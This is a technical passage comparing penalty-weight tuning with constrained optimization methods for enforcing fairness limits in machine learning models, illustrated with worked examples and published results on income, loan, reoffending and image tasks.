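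The same weight can be strict on one dataset and lenient on another. A squared penalty with weight λ leaves a gap of about μ/λ, and the multiplier μ depends on the data and the network. If λ is 30, the gap is 0.01 when μ is 0.3 and 0.04 when μ is 1.2. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a weight that works for one architecture or dataset may fail on another. They expect target levels to transfer more easily, because a target is in the same units as the constraint.

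*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) uses a penalty to limit how much a prediction changes when a customer's protected attribute changes. The researchers tuned the penalty's weight, λ, by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the rest, repeating until each fifth has been used for testing. They looked for a weight at which both the loss and the unfairness were low, and chose λ = 1 for one insurance dataset and λ = 5 for another.

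The right weight also depends on the form of the penalty. The experiments in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) needed weights from 0.001 to 100 for a penalty that adds up the groups' gaps, and from 0.1 to 5,000 for one based on the worst subgroup. The second penalty multiplies each subgroup's gap by that subgroup's share of the population, so the gap for a subgroup with 1% of the population is divided by 100.

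### Grids and trade-off curves

The simplest procedure is a grid search. The engineer sets aside a validation set, trains one model for each weight on a list, discards the models whose validation gap exceeds the tolerance, and keeps the most accurate of the rest. Troxell and colleagues used a similar procedure but took the smallest weight that met the constraints.

In one application of the method, a model predicted hourly wages from the records of 1,200 employees. For each of five yes/no attributes, such as gender or being a manager, the average predicted wage had to match the average actual wage in both groups, giving ten constraints.

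| Weight λ | Constraints met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |

Raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 increased the error by 12% without satisfying any more constraints. The rule selects λ = 100, but the smallest sufficient weight could be anywhere between 10 and 100, and locating it more precisely would require more runs on a finer grid.

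If nobody has set a tolerance, the engineer can train with many penalty weights, plot accuracy against the fairness gap, and let the user pick a point on the curve. The same runs can be reused for any tolerance set later. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* swept 17 weights for its own method, which also had a second setting with seven candidate values. Trying every combination takes 119 runs. Penalizing two fairness gaps, with 17 candidate weights each, would take 289 runs.

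The penalty can also change which learning rate or network size works best, and retuning those at every weight multiplies the number of training runs again. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) describes a procedure that needs fewer runs. The modeller holds out 30% of the training data, tunes the ordinary settings with λ = 0, keeps them fixed while trying different weights, and retunes them once after choosing a weight. The final retuning can change the gap, so the modeller has to measure it again.

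### Bisection

Bisection needs fewer runs than a grid if the gap falls steadily as the weight rises. The engineer starts with one weight that is too small and one that is too large, and trains at a weight between them. This is usually their geometric mean, because weights can span several powers of ten. If the gap is still too large, the new weight replaces the lower end; otherwise it replaces the upper end.

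The gap does fall steadily if every run finds the lowest possible total. Suppose model A is the best at weight λ_A and model B at a larger weight λ_B, with penalties P_A and P_B before weighting. Then

f_A + λ_A P_A ≤ f_B + λ_A P_B

f_B + λ_B P_B ≤ f_A + λ_B P_A

Adding the two lines gives (λ_B − λ_A)(P_B − P_A) ≤ 0, so P_B cannot exceed P_A when λ_B > λ_A. This argument holds without convexity but requires exact minima, which network training rarely finds, so when two runs use neighbouring weights, the one with the larger weight can end with the larger penalty.

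Ramirez and colleagues used bisection to choose λ for a digit classifier that could keep at most half of its weights active. They started with runs at λ = 0.001 and λ = 1, then tried 0.032, 0.178, 0.422, 0.274 and 0.221, stopping with 50.5% of the weights active. Strictly, that still breaks the limit, and the best model that met it had 46.9% active. The seven runs narrowed λ to a range spanning a factor of 1.24. A grid that fine over the original range would have needed 33 runs, but with enough machines they could all run at once, whereas each new bisection run depends on earlier results.

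The seven runs took nearly an hour at about eight minutes each, while a constrained method can reach the target in one run. But this example concerns sparsity, which the program can calculate from the network's parameters. A fairness gap has to be estimated from a sample of people, and one misleading estimate can make the search permanently discard the half of the range that contains the right weight.

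The gap can also jump, as it does with a linear penalty in the cosine example. There, bisection for a tolerance of 0.5 would converge to λ = 1 and never produce a gap between 0 and 1.

### Raising the weight within one run

An engineer can also search for the weight during a single run:

1. Start with a small λ and train for a while.
2. Measure the gap on a large sample.
3. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, double λ. Otherwise leave it alone.
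4. Continue training and repeat the check.

In the convex example with a plain squared penalty and a tolerance of 0.05, doubling λ from 1 to 2 to 4 reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.067 to 0.04. A weight of 3 would have been enough, so doubling overshoots a little. The search takes about as much compute as one training run plus the measurements.

The weight never decreases, so a single measurement that happens to overstate the gap raises the penalty for the rest of the run. Primal-dual methods avoid this by lowering the multiplier when the gap is within the tolerance. A low starting weight can also trap training at an infeasible point, as in the cosine example.

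### A dataset on which tuning failed

Troxell and colleagues also tried to tune a penalty for a model that predicted which businesses would default, using 2,102 loan applications to the United States Small Business Administration. The constraint allowed the model's average raw output, before conversion to a probability, to differ by at most 0.01 between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. For probabilities near one half, that is a difference in probability of only 0.0025.

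They repeated the search on 25 random splits of the data. Small increases in λ often produced a model that predicted default for every business or for none, whether the penalty was squared or absolute-value. The size of the constraint violation also varied widely between the validation and test sets, so a weight that looked right on one could be wrong on the other. They gave up choosing a weight and reported only λ = 1000. At that weight the constraints held in every split, but the model again made the same prediction for every business, and a standard measure of how well it ranked risky borrowers above safe ones fell by about 45%.

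When the tolerance is very strict and there is little data, the penalty may leave the network few better options than giving everyone the same output. Mini-batch noise, which pushes scores together, could add to the effect, but the experiment does not separate these causes. The problem also occurred on two larger datasets of over 100,000 face images each, where validation led to weights nearly as extreme and the networks were about 50% and 55% accurate on yes/no questions.

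### Separate weights for separate groups

With several groups, a single penalty weight can close one gap and leave another open. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each group its own weight. Their model predicted which patients would progress to kidney failure, and each gap was the true positive rate of white patients minus that of another group.

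The procedure draws random sets of weights, with one weight per group, and evaluates each set by five-fold cross-validation. It keeps the set with the lowest value of

α × (unfairness remaining) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost)

The first quantity is a fraction of the unpenalised model's unfairness, and the second is a fraction of the distance between that model's accuracy and 50%. The user chooses α between 0 and 1. With 40 sets, the number used for the main simulation results, the search takes 200 fits. That is practical for logistic regression but would take a lot of compute for a large network.

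In a test on 67,901 patients, the gaps without a penalty were 0.06 for Black patients, 0.08 for Hispanic non-white patients and 0.15 for Asian patients. When the score weighted groups by size, the first two gaps closed and accuracy stayed at 95%, but the gap for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample, was still 0.10. Some scores based on the worst-off group cut that gap to 0.04 or 0.02, but the share of kidney failures the model detected fell from 38% to 32% or 27%.

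When groups were weighted by size, all ten values of α from 0.1 to 0.99 led to the same weights. The α setting, which was meant to express the user's preference, therefore had no effect. The method of combining the groups determined whether the smallest one benefited.

### Computing the weight from a tolerance

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, calculate the weight for a form of linear regression. They first remove from the ordinary predictors everything that a linear regression on the sensitive attribute can explain. The model then uses the cleaned predictors and the attribute, whose coefficient is a. The user sets a cap r on the share of the predictions' variance that comes from the attribute, and the weight λ in the penalty λa² is calculated from r. For two equally large groups, the gap in average predictions is 2a, so the penalty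 is proportional to the square of this gap.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the cleaned predictors' coefficients, which do not depend on λ.
2. Fit a without a penalty. If the attribute's share is already at most r, set λ = 0.
3. Otherwise, find the λ at which the share equals r.

The attribute's share of the variance in the predictions falls steadily as λ rises, so only one λ meets the cap exactly, and a simple numerical search finds it without refitting the rest of the model. For a single attribute with variance 1, the penalty multiplies the attribute's coefficient a by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of people. Suppose n is 1,000, a is 0.3 before the penalty and the cleaned predictors contribute a variance of 0.36. The attribute's share is then 0.09/0.45, or 20%. Reducing it to 5% means shrinking a to 0.138, which takes a λ of about 1,180. With 10,000 people and otherwise identical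 figures, the same 5% cap takes a λ of about 11,800, because this method sums the squared errors instead of averaging them.

The method uses group membership as a predictor, which Nakamoto and colleagues point out is unsuitable for some problems.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, start from a tolerance too. Principal component analysis summarises many measurements by a few combinations of them. Their penalty is λ times the largest regret, where a group's regret is the extra error it suffers compared with a summary made for that group alone. Let V(λ) be the lowest achievable total of average error and penalty, and let τ be the largest regret the user allows. The right weight is the one that maximises

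V(λ) − λτ

The slope of V at λ is the regret that remains after training with that penalty weight, so the expression rises with λ while the regret exceeds τ and falls once the regret is below τ. Bisection finds the peak if the regret changes continuously with λ, and each value of λ it tries requires one training run.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the regret in the whole population exceeds the tolerance τ by at most 2re, where r is the number of combinations and e measures the error in estimating the groups' variances and covariances from a sample. The tolerance must exceed the smallest achievable regret by more than 2re.

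Their calculation relies on a convex version of the problem. In the cosine example with a tolerance of 0.5, V(λ) equals λ up to λ = 1 and stays at 1 after that, so V(λ) − 0.5λ peaks at λ = 1. But no linear weight gives the constrained solution in that example. With a network, training also may not find the lowest total, so it cannot reliably measure V.

### Do constrained methods avoid the tuning?

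With a primal-dual method, the engineer chooses a dual step size instead of λ. The step size controls how fast the multiplier changes. Ramirez and colleagues argue that it affects how the constrained problem is solved, while λ determines which problem is solved, so a poor λ can lead to solving the wrong one. In their tests, the method added little computation per run (5.2% and 1.6%), so they think repeated training to tune λ takes more computation.

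One experiment compared penalty weights with dual step sizes on a linear classifier that had to put at least 70% of 400 points in one class, using 20 values of each from 0 to 100. Every penalty weight except 2.15 left the share near 50% or pushed it to nearly 100%. Of the 20 dual step sizes, 15 reached 70% or missed it by a single point.

The comparison favours the constrained method in one respect, because its multiplier responded to actual decisions, while the penalty had to use average probabilities. Penalty weights and step sizes are also different quantities, so trying the same numbers for both does not make the comparison equal.

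Kliachkin and colleagues trained networks to predict income while limiting the differences in loss between five marital-status groups. They needed substantial preliminary computation to find a good penalty weight, 0.4, and both the loss and the constraints were sensitive to it. The constrained methods were less sensitive, especially a smoothed augmented Lagrangian.

But those methods had more settings, which Kliachkin and colleagues also tuned on validation data. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had five in this task. Some settings did not transfer from a similar task with two racial groups in another state. For Stochastic Ghost, one setting changed from 20 to 1 and another from 0.8 to 0.1.

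The distinction between the two kinds of setting is clearest for a convex problem and a long training run. Every dual step size that converges then leads to a constrained solution, while different linear or plain squared penalties generally lead to different models. The distinction weakens in a short run, where the dual step size can determine whether the model meets the requirement. In the 70% experiment, a dual step size of 0.001 had reached only 60% after 10,000 steps. Some constrained methods also have settings that change the requirement itself. The penalty parameter in Bosák and colleagues' method tightens the constraint when batches are noisy, and the switching subgradient method has a tolerance that temporarily allows violations.

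In a convex problem, a penalty on the excess over the tolerance steers training toward the constrained solution. Once λ is large enough, its value mainly affects how closely and how quickly training reaches that solution. The argument of Ramirez and colleagues is therefore strong against fixed linear penalties, which it explicitly targets, but much weaker against penalties on the excess.

### A tuning plan for one tolerance and two groups

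Suppose a lender requires approval rates in two groups to differ by at most 0.05. It has a training set, a validation set with 5,000 people from each group, and a test set held back until the end. With approval rates near 50%, the validation gap has a standard error of 0.01. To allow for chance, the lender subtracts two standard errors from the limit and looks for a penalty weight that gives a validation gap of at most 0.03.

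It trains with a squared penalty on the gap in average scores, using one of the unbiased batch estimates, but measures the validation gap on actual approvals. Before adding the penalty, it tunes the learning rate and network size, as any network requires. If the gap responds to the penalty weight as in the earlier convex example, the search goes as follows.

| Weight λ | Validation gap | Decision |
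|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | A penalty is needed |
| 1 | 0.100 | Too large, so multiply the weight by 10 |
| 10 | 0.018 | Smaller than necessary, so reduce the weight |
| 6 | 0.029 | Accept |

The last weight, λ = 6, comes from the leftover-gap rule. At λ = 10 the leftover gap is 0.018, so the multiplier is about 10 × 0.018 = 0.18, and dividing this by the permitted gap of 0.03 gives 6. The plain squared penalty also penalises permitted gaps, but this does no harm here. If training finds the lowest total of loss and penalty at λ = 6, any model with a lower loss must have a larger gap, because otherwise its total would be lower too.

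The lender then takes four more steps:

1. It checks that the model still approves some applicants and refuses others, and that it is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer.
2. It trains twice more at λ = 6 from different random starting weights. If any of the three gaps exceeds 0.03, it raises λ and repeats the runs.
3. It retunes the learning rate at the chosen weight, which takes perhaps four runs, and measures the gap again.
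4. It measures the gap once on the test set.

Without repeats, the penalty adds nine training runs: three to find the weight, two to check it and four to retune. If the gap drops from well above 0.03 to almost zero between two nearby weights, the lender should stop bisecting and either accept the fairer model or switch to a constrained method. If the test gap is above 0.05, the lender needs new test data before trying another weight, because a test set used to choose λ becomes a second validation set.

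## How do methods that keep the constraint work, and do they do better?

If a method keeps the constraint, it checks during training whether the group gap is within its tolerance and adjusts the training accordingly. Many such methods raise or lower a Lagrange multiplier. Others switch between lowering the loss and narrowing the gap, or correct the network's outputs directly. In published tests, these methods beat penalties most clearly when the tolerance was very strict, and a well-tuned penalty did about as well when the tolerance was looser. Few of the tests used a squared penalty, and several used very small networks.

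### Adjusting a multiplier during training

Basic primal-dual training alternates two updates. For the requirement g ≤ δ, they are

new θ = θ − η (∇f + μ ∇g)

new μ = max(0, μ + α (g − δ))

where η is the step size for the network's weights and α is the step size for the multiplier. The maximum keeps the multiplier from falling below zero. A limit on gaps in both directions takes a second multiplier, for −g ≤ δ.

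The multiplier μ adds up past violations, which can make training overshoot. In the convex example, the loss is ½ (g − 0.20)², the tolerance is 0.05 and the correct multiplier is 0.15. Training starts at a gap of 0.20 with μ = 0, and the gap takes time to respond as μ rises. By the time the gap reaches 0.05, μ has passed 0.15, so the gap keeps shrinking. If both step sizes are small and α is four times η, the gap falls to about −0.02, rises to 0.08 and settles at 0.05 after smaller and smaller swings. The swings disappear if α is at most a quarter of η, although a much smaller α makes μ slow to reach 0.15.

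In a non-convex problem, the swings may never stop, because there may be no single model at which training can settle, as in the cosine example.

### Adding a squared penalty to the multiplier

For the requirement g = 0, the augmented Lagrangian is the total

f(θ) + μ g(θ) + (λ/2) g(θ)²

The classical method trains until this total is at its lowest, adds λg to μ, and trains again. At the lowest point, the push from the loss balances μ + λg, so μ + λg is a better estimate of the correct multiplier than μ was. In the convex example with λ = 9, training with a given μ leaves a gap of (0.20 − μ)/10.

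| Round | Multiplier μ | Gap after training | Weight a squared penalty alone would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.002 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.0002 | 999 |

The gap shrinks tenfold per round while the weight stays at 9, so training doesn't need the tiny steps that a weight of 999 would require. The squared term also damps the swings of primal-dual training. In the overshooting example, a squared penalty of weight 3 on the difference between the gap and the tolerance stops them.

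Kliachkin and colleagues tested a smoothed augmented Lagrangian that updates the multipliers after every batch and resets them to zero if they grow past a cap. It turns each inequality c ≤ 0 into an equality c + s = 0, where s is an extra variable that training adjusts and keeps at zero or above. To steady training, it also pulls the network's weights towards a running average of their past values. They also tested the method without this pull, as a plain augmented Lagrangian.

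### Deciding at every step

At each step, the switching subgradient method estimates the constraint on a batch. If the estimate is within a small margin of the limit, the method takes a step that lowers the loss, and otherwise it takes a step that narrows the gap. It returns a model drawn at random from the later steps. It uses neither a penalty nor a multiplier.

The share of steps spent on the constraint works like a multiplier. If that share is q and all steps have the same size, the average gradient followed is (1 − q)∇f + q∇g. This is zero at the constrained solution when q/(1 − q) = μ, so a multiplier of 0.3 corresponds to spending about 23% of the steps on the constraint. Batch noise upsets this balance. With 64 people from each group and approval rates near 50%, the batch gap of a perfectly fair model exceeds 0.05 in either direction in 57% of batches, so fewer than half of the steps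 lower the loss.

Stochastic Ghost, whose correction for batch bias appeared earlier, also takes account of the constraint at every step. It replaces the constraint with its tangent and looks for the step that lowers the loss most while satisfying the tangent version. With one constraint, the step is −(∇f + μ∇g)/τ, where τ is a setting that controls the step's length and

μ = max(0, (τ(g − δ) − ∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²)

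The method computes a new multiplier μ at each step instead of building one up over time, so noise in a batch directly affects μ without any averaging. If no permitted step satisfies the tangent version of the constraint, the method loosens that version.

### The penalty-barrier method

The Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method of Bosák and colleagues uses the transformed constraint that mini-batch noise makes stricter. For a constraint c ≤ 0, such as c = g − δ, it adds μ p φ(c/p) to the loss, where

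φ(t) = t + t²/2 if t ≥ −½

φ(t) = −¼ log(−2t) − ⅜ if t < −½

Near the limit and beyond it, the squared part of this term has weight μ/p. Well inside the limit, the logarithm takes over and the push fades gradually as the model moves away from the limit. Each training step has three parts:

1. The optimiser Adam updates the network's weights to lower the total, with a pull towards a running average of past weights.
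2. Each multiplier μ becomes μ × (γ + (1 − γ) φ′(c/p)), where φ′ is the slope of φ and γ is a setting just below 1.
3. Each p shrinks if its constraint is violated and grows if it is satisfied, between a floor and a ceiling.

With a violation of 0.1, p = 1 and γ = 0.9, φ′ is 1.1 and the multiplier μ rises by 1%. With p = 0.1 it rises by 10%. If the constraint is satisfied by a wide margin, say c = −1 with p = 1, the multiplier falls by 7.5%. Each update multiplies μ by a positive number, so μ must start above zero.

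An alternative rule keeps p proportional to μ. The squared penalty's weight μ/p is then constant, and the method closely resembles an augmented Lagrangian. The standard rule strengthens the squared penalty only for the constraints the model violates. Neither rule helps in the single-neuron example, where all the gradients are zero.

### Limiting yes/no decisions

A gap in approval rates has no useful gradient, so updating the network's weights requires a smooth surrogate. The multiplier's update uses only the value of the gap. Cotter and colleagues therefore update the weights with the surrogate and the multiplier with the gap in actual decisions. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the gap in average scores (the surrogate) is 0.03 and the gap in approval rates is 0.08. A method that uses the surrogate for both updates would lower the multiplier, while theirs would raise it.

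In their version of the two-player game, the second player divides a total weight of 1 between the loss and the constraints. When the network violates a constraint, weight moves from the loss to that constraint. The method saves the network after every round and draws one of the saved networks at random for each decision. The probability of drawing a network is proportional to the loss's weight in its round, so networks from rounds with serious violations are rarely used.

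The cosine example shows such a mixture. Suppose an ordinary multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the optimizer finds the x with the lowest total in each round. Until the multiplier reaches 1, the best x is the infeasible end, where the gap of 1 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 per round. It reaches 1 after 20 rounds, and the solution then alternates between the two ends. Over 1,000 rounds the average gap is 0.51, because the first 20 rounds were all at the infeasible end.

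A linear program then chooses the probabilities for the saved networks that minimise the average loss while satisfying the constraints on average. Its solution uses at most m + 1 networks for m constraints. In the cosine example, it finds the even mixture of the two ends.

Cotter and colleagues prove that the mixture nearly satisfies the actual constraints on average, and that its loss is nearly as low as that of the best single model that satisfies the surrogate constraints. The proof assumes that every round comes close to the lowest possible total. Nobody can guarantee this for a network, so they used ordinary gradient steps in the experiments.

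One experiment used a network with 10 hidden units to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data, with 4,320 people for training and 1,225 for testing. Under the constraint, the share of reoffenders whom the model flagged in each of four groups (Black, white, male and female) could exceed the overall share by at most 5 percentage points.

| Training | Test error | Largest excess over the limit, in points |
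|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.1% | 10.8 |
| Surrogate for both updates, mixture of up to five networks | 36.8% | 2.8 |
| Actual decisions for the multipliers, mixture of up to five networks | 31.7% | 1.1 |
| Actual decisions for the multipliers, last network only | 31.6% | 4.8 |

Using actual decisions to update the multipliers removed most of the violation with almost no loss of accuracy, while using the surrogate for both updates lowered accuracy by more than five points. The result was similar on a Google task with 19 constraints, which involved matching descriptions of businesses. Both approaches met the constraints on the training data, but the error was 24.1% with the surrogate for both updates and 17.5% with actual decisions for the multipliers.

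The last network of the COMPAS run broke the limit by more than four times as much as the mixture did. But a simpler version of the method, with ordinary multiplier updates and no guarantee, produced a single network with 31.0% error and every group within the limit. Cotter and colleagues chose it from the whole run using a rule that balanced training loss against violation. So a lender may not need to choose at random between models if it saves networks throughout training and compares them.

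### A layer that corrects the outputs

Troxell and colleagues add a final layer that replaces a batch of outputs with the closest batch that satisfies the constraint, measuring closeness by the sum of squared changes. With one constraint on the gap between two group averages, the layer shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. If the excess over the tolerance is e and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members in the batch, the shifts are

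group 1: e × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

group 2: e × n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

towards each other. Suppose a batch has 80 people from group 1 with an average score of 0.62 and 20 from group 2 with an average of 0.36, and the tolerance is 0.05. The excess is 0.21. The layer lowers every score in group 1 by 0.042 and raises every score in group 2 by 0.168, which leaves a gap of exactly 0.05. The smaller group moves more because moving it changes fewer scores.

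A lender could instead apply the same correction after ordinary training, as is common, but training with the layer in place lets the network's weights adapt to the correction. When the constraint is binding, the layer removes the part of each gradient that would change the gap and passes on the rest unchanged.

The layer requires each person's group when the model is in use, and one person's output depends on who else is in the batch. If every batch has the same group proportions, satisfying the constraint in each batch also satisfies it overall. Small batches reduce accuracy, because forcing a handful of people to have nearly equal group averages limits how much their outputs can differ. In a task that classified faces as over or under 30, with 14 groups, ResNet-18 was 76.9% accurate with batches of 256. With batches of 14, one person per group, it was 57.6% accurate, slightly above the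 55% that the collapsed models reached.

For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict correction with a penalty on the batch's gap. Like a multiplier, the penalty's weight rises after batches that exceed the tolerance and falls after batches within it. They prove that the long-run average of the batch gaps, weighted by batch size, ends up within the tolerance. With batches of 14, accuracy rose only to 59.4%.

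### What the studies used for comparison

The four studies constrained different quantities and compared their methods with different baselines.

| Study and task | Constrained quantity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Kliachkin and colleagues, income in Oklahoma | Gap in average loss | Penalty on the gap in accuracy |
| Kliachkin and colleagues, income in Virginia | Gap in average loss | Absolute-value penalty on the same gaps |
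| Bosák and colleagues, income, occupation and images | Gap in average loss | Training without a penalty |
| Troxell and colleagues, loan defaults and faces | Gap in average raw output | Squared penalty |
| Troxell and colleagues, wages and synthetic data | Gaps in average prediction or error | Absolute-value penalty |
| Cotter and colleagues, reoffending | True positive rates | Training without a constraint, and multipliers with a surrogate throughout |

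Among the studies in the table, only Troxell and colleagues used squared penalties, in their loan and face tasks, and they estimated the gap from each batch without correcting for noise. None of the studies compared an unbiased squared penalty, such as FERMI, with a constrained method.

### Income prediction in Oklahoma

The Oklahoma task used US Census data on 17,917 people, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. The network predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, as 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people did. It had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, or about 2,700 weights, and did not take race as an input. The constraint limited the difference in average log loss between the two groups to at most 0.005.

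Kliachkin and colleagues trained with each method ten times and averaged the test results. By their formulas, the rate score below is half the gap in how often the model predicted a high income, and the error-rate score is half the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Method | Rate score | Error-rate score | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
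| Training with a penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

The augmented Lagrangian methods narrowed the gaps in decisions more than the penalty did, but their error rates were 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points higher. The difference between the smoothed version and the penalty on the error-rate score, 0.033, is about three times its standard error over the ten runs, so it is unlikely to come from the random starting weights alone. The plain augmented Lagrangian method worsened a third score, which measures whether people with the same prediction are equally likely to have a high income in both groups. This score rose from 0.061 with plain training to 0.221 on the test set, although it was low on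 the training set, and Kliachkin and colleagues do not explain why.

The table tests the methods only indirectly, because they constrained the gap in loss, while its scores measure gaps in decisions. The penalty was on a third quantity, the gap in accuracy. The validation runs used to tune the methods allow a more direct comparison, because they record the loss and how far the loss gap exceeded its limit. Each row below averages five 30-second runs.

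| Method and setting | Validation loss | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| Penalty, weight 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Penalty, weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Penalty, weight 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian, fast network steps | 0.422 | 0.011 |
| Plain augmented Lagrangian, slow network steps | 0.445 | 0.007 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.567 | 0.003 |

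At an excess of about 0.01, the penalty was at least as good as the augmented Lagrangian, with a loss of 0.406 against 0.422. Closer to the limit, the augmented Lagrangian was clearly better. At an excess of 0.007 its loss was 0.445, while the best penalised run at that excess, with a penalty weight of 3 and a larger learning rate, had a loss of 0.523. A penalty weight of 4 nearly met the limit, but its loss of 0.676 was barely below the 0.693 of a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5.

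The evidence for the constrained method is weaker than these figures suggest. The penalty's loss jumps between weights 2 and 3, and nobody tried a weight in between. The excess also varied between runs by about as much as its average, which was 0.008 for both the augmented Lagrangian and the penalty at weight 3.

The switching subgradient method had the opposite problem to plain training. Its best setting met the limit almost exactly but lowered the loss little, as expected from the calculation about noisy batches when the tolerance is so small. When Kliachkin and colleagues reduced its constraint step size from 0.05 to 0.025, the loss fell from 0.626 to 0.469 and the excess rose from 0 to 0.018. No setting gave both a low loss and a small excess.

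### Five groups in Virginia

The Virginia task was also to predict income, with five groups defined by marital status. Each group's average loss could differ from the mean over groups by at most 0.05, ten times the Oklahoma limit. The penalty was λ times the sum of the absolute values of these differences, so it acted on the same quantities as the constraint.

| Method | Validation loss | Largest excess over the limit |
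|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Absolute-value penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Absolute-value penalty, λ = 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Absolute-value penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.550 | 0 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.530 | 0 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.519 | 0.001 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.587 | 0.007 |

Among the runs that came within 0.001 of the limit, the penalty with λ = 0.4 had the lowest loss. In the final comparison, plain training exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Penalised training met every constraint on the training data and performed about as well overall as the constrained methods, but on the test data it eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people. The three constrained methods stayed within the limits.

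The penalty may have done better here than in Oklahoma because it acted on the right quantity and the limit was looser. It also didn't need a large weight, because it was an absolute-value penalty.

### Many groups at once

Bosák and colleagues tested the penalty-barrier method on tasks with more constraints, limiting the difference in average loss between every pair of groups to 0.1. The income task covered 98,925 people in Florida, divided by sex and marital status into six groups, with 30 constraints. The Dutch census task predicted whether a person had a high-level occupation, using 60,000 records in 18 groups by sex and age, with 306 constraints. In the CIFAR-10 task, a network sorted 60,000 small images into ten classes, each treated as a group, with 90 constraints. The networks for the first two tasks had two hidden layers of at most 128 neurons each, and the image network had two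 convolutional and three ordinary layers.

Each cell below gives the training loss and, in brackets, the largest excess over the limit.

| Task | Adam, no constraint | Penalty-barrier | Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | Switching subgradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida income | 0.305 (0.210) | 0.350 (0.002) | 0.351 (0.000) | 0.623 (0.000) |
| Dutch census | 0.394 (0.497) | 0.470 (0.006) | 0.478 (0.003) | 0.669 (0.000) |
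| CIFAR-10 | 0.161 (0.167) | 0.016 (0.000) | 1.380 (0.000) | 2.203 (0.000) |

On the two census tasks, the penalty-barrier method and the augmented Lagrangian performed about equally well, and meeting the constraints raised the loss by 15% to 21%. The switching method met the constraints by learning almost nothing. Its losses were close to 0.693 for the yes/no tasks and 2.303 for ten classes, which are the losses of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

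On CIFAR-10, the penalty-barrier method reached a lower loss than Adam without constraints. A constraint cannot lower the best achievable loss, so Adam had not reached it. Bosák and colleagues suggest that the constraints kept training from concentrating on the easier classes. The way they picked results may also have contributed to the gap. For each method, they reported the setting with the lowest loss among those that roughly met the constraints, or the least unfair setting if none did. Adam did not meet the constraints, so its reported run may not be the one with its lowest loss.

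Some runs may have violated the constraints even where the entry is 0.000. Bosák and colleagues averaged each constraint over five runs before measuring the excess, so slack in one run can cancel a violation in another. They also measured everything on the training data, and they tried 360 settings for their own penalty-barrier method but 100 for the augmented Lagrangian, which gave their method more chances to find a good setting.

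The tuning also indicates which parts of the methods matter. On both census tasks, the augmented Lagrangian method did best with a squared-penalty weight of zero, and the only other value tried was 1. The winning method was therefore ordinary primal-dual training with a pull towards past weights. In the penalty-barrier method, averaging the multipliers over steps mattered most. Without it, the CIFAR-10 loss rose from 0.016 to 2.117. With the rule that makes the method resemble an augmented Lagrangian, the loss was 0.750.

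### The fairness layer against penalties

Troxell and colleagues, who tested tasks with extremely strict tolerances, found the largest advantage over penalties. In their loan-default task, the network trained with a penalty made the same prediction for every business. The layer met the same constraints and ranked risky borrowers 1.46% better on average than a correction applied after training.

The penalty had also failed on the two face-image tasks, which were to detect smiles in over 200,000 photos and to classify age in over 100,000. The networks were five image models, including ResNet-18 and several larger ones. In the smile task, the groups' average raw outputs could differ by at most 0.001. The layer gave accuracies of 81% to 92%, and correcting the outputs after training gave 81% to 89%. When Troxell and colleagues loosened the tolerance to 0.01, the squared penalty's accuracy rose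 from 50% to 71% with ResNet-18 and to 65% with another network, but it stayed at 50% to 52% with the other three.

A squared penalty without a correction for batch noise is almost certain to fail at such tolerances. If the multiplier is 0.1, leaving a gap of 0.001 requires a weight λ of about 100. If raw outputs within a group have a standard deviation of 2 and a batch has 32 people from each of two groups, the batch gap has a variance of 0.25. The penalty (λ/2)ĝ² then averages 12.5 for a perfectly fair model, while a model that gives everybody the same output has no penalty and a log loss of 0.693. The experiment is evidence against the uncorrected squared penalty at extreme tolerances. An unbiased estimate of the squared gap from the same batches would not add this extra penalty on average.

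The layer's lead over a correction after training is less certain. When the tolerance was loosened in the smile task, the layer's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.5% with one network and from 91.5% to 89.8% with another. A looser tolerance cannot make the best possible model less accurate, so differences of about two points can arise between training runs. In several cases, the layer's lead was no larger than that.

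Absolute-value penalties did better in the other tasks. On the wage data, the layer met all ten constraints with a mean squared error of 0.0834. Among the penalties, only the one with λ = 100 met them all, and its error was about 12% higher. Correcting the predictions after training gave almost the same error as the layer, 0.0838, but lowered the predicted wages of 319 employees by up to 5%.

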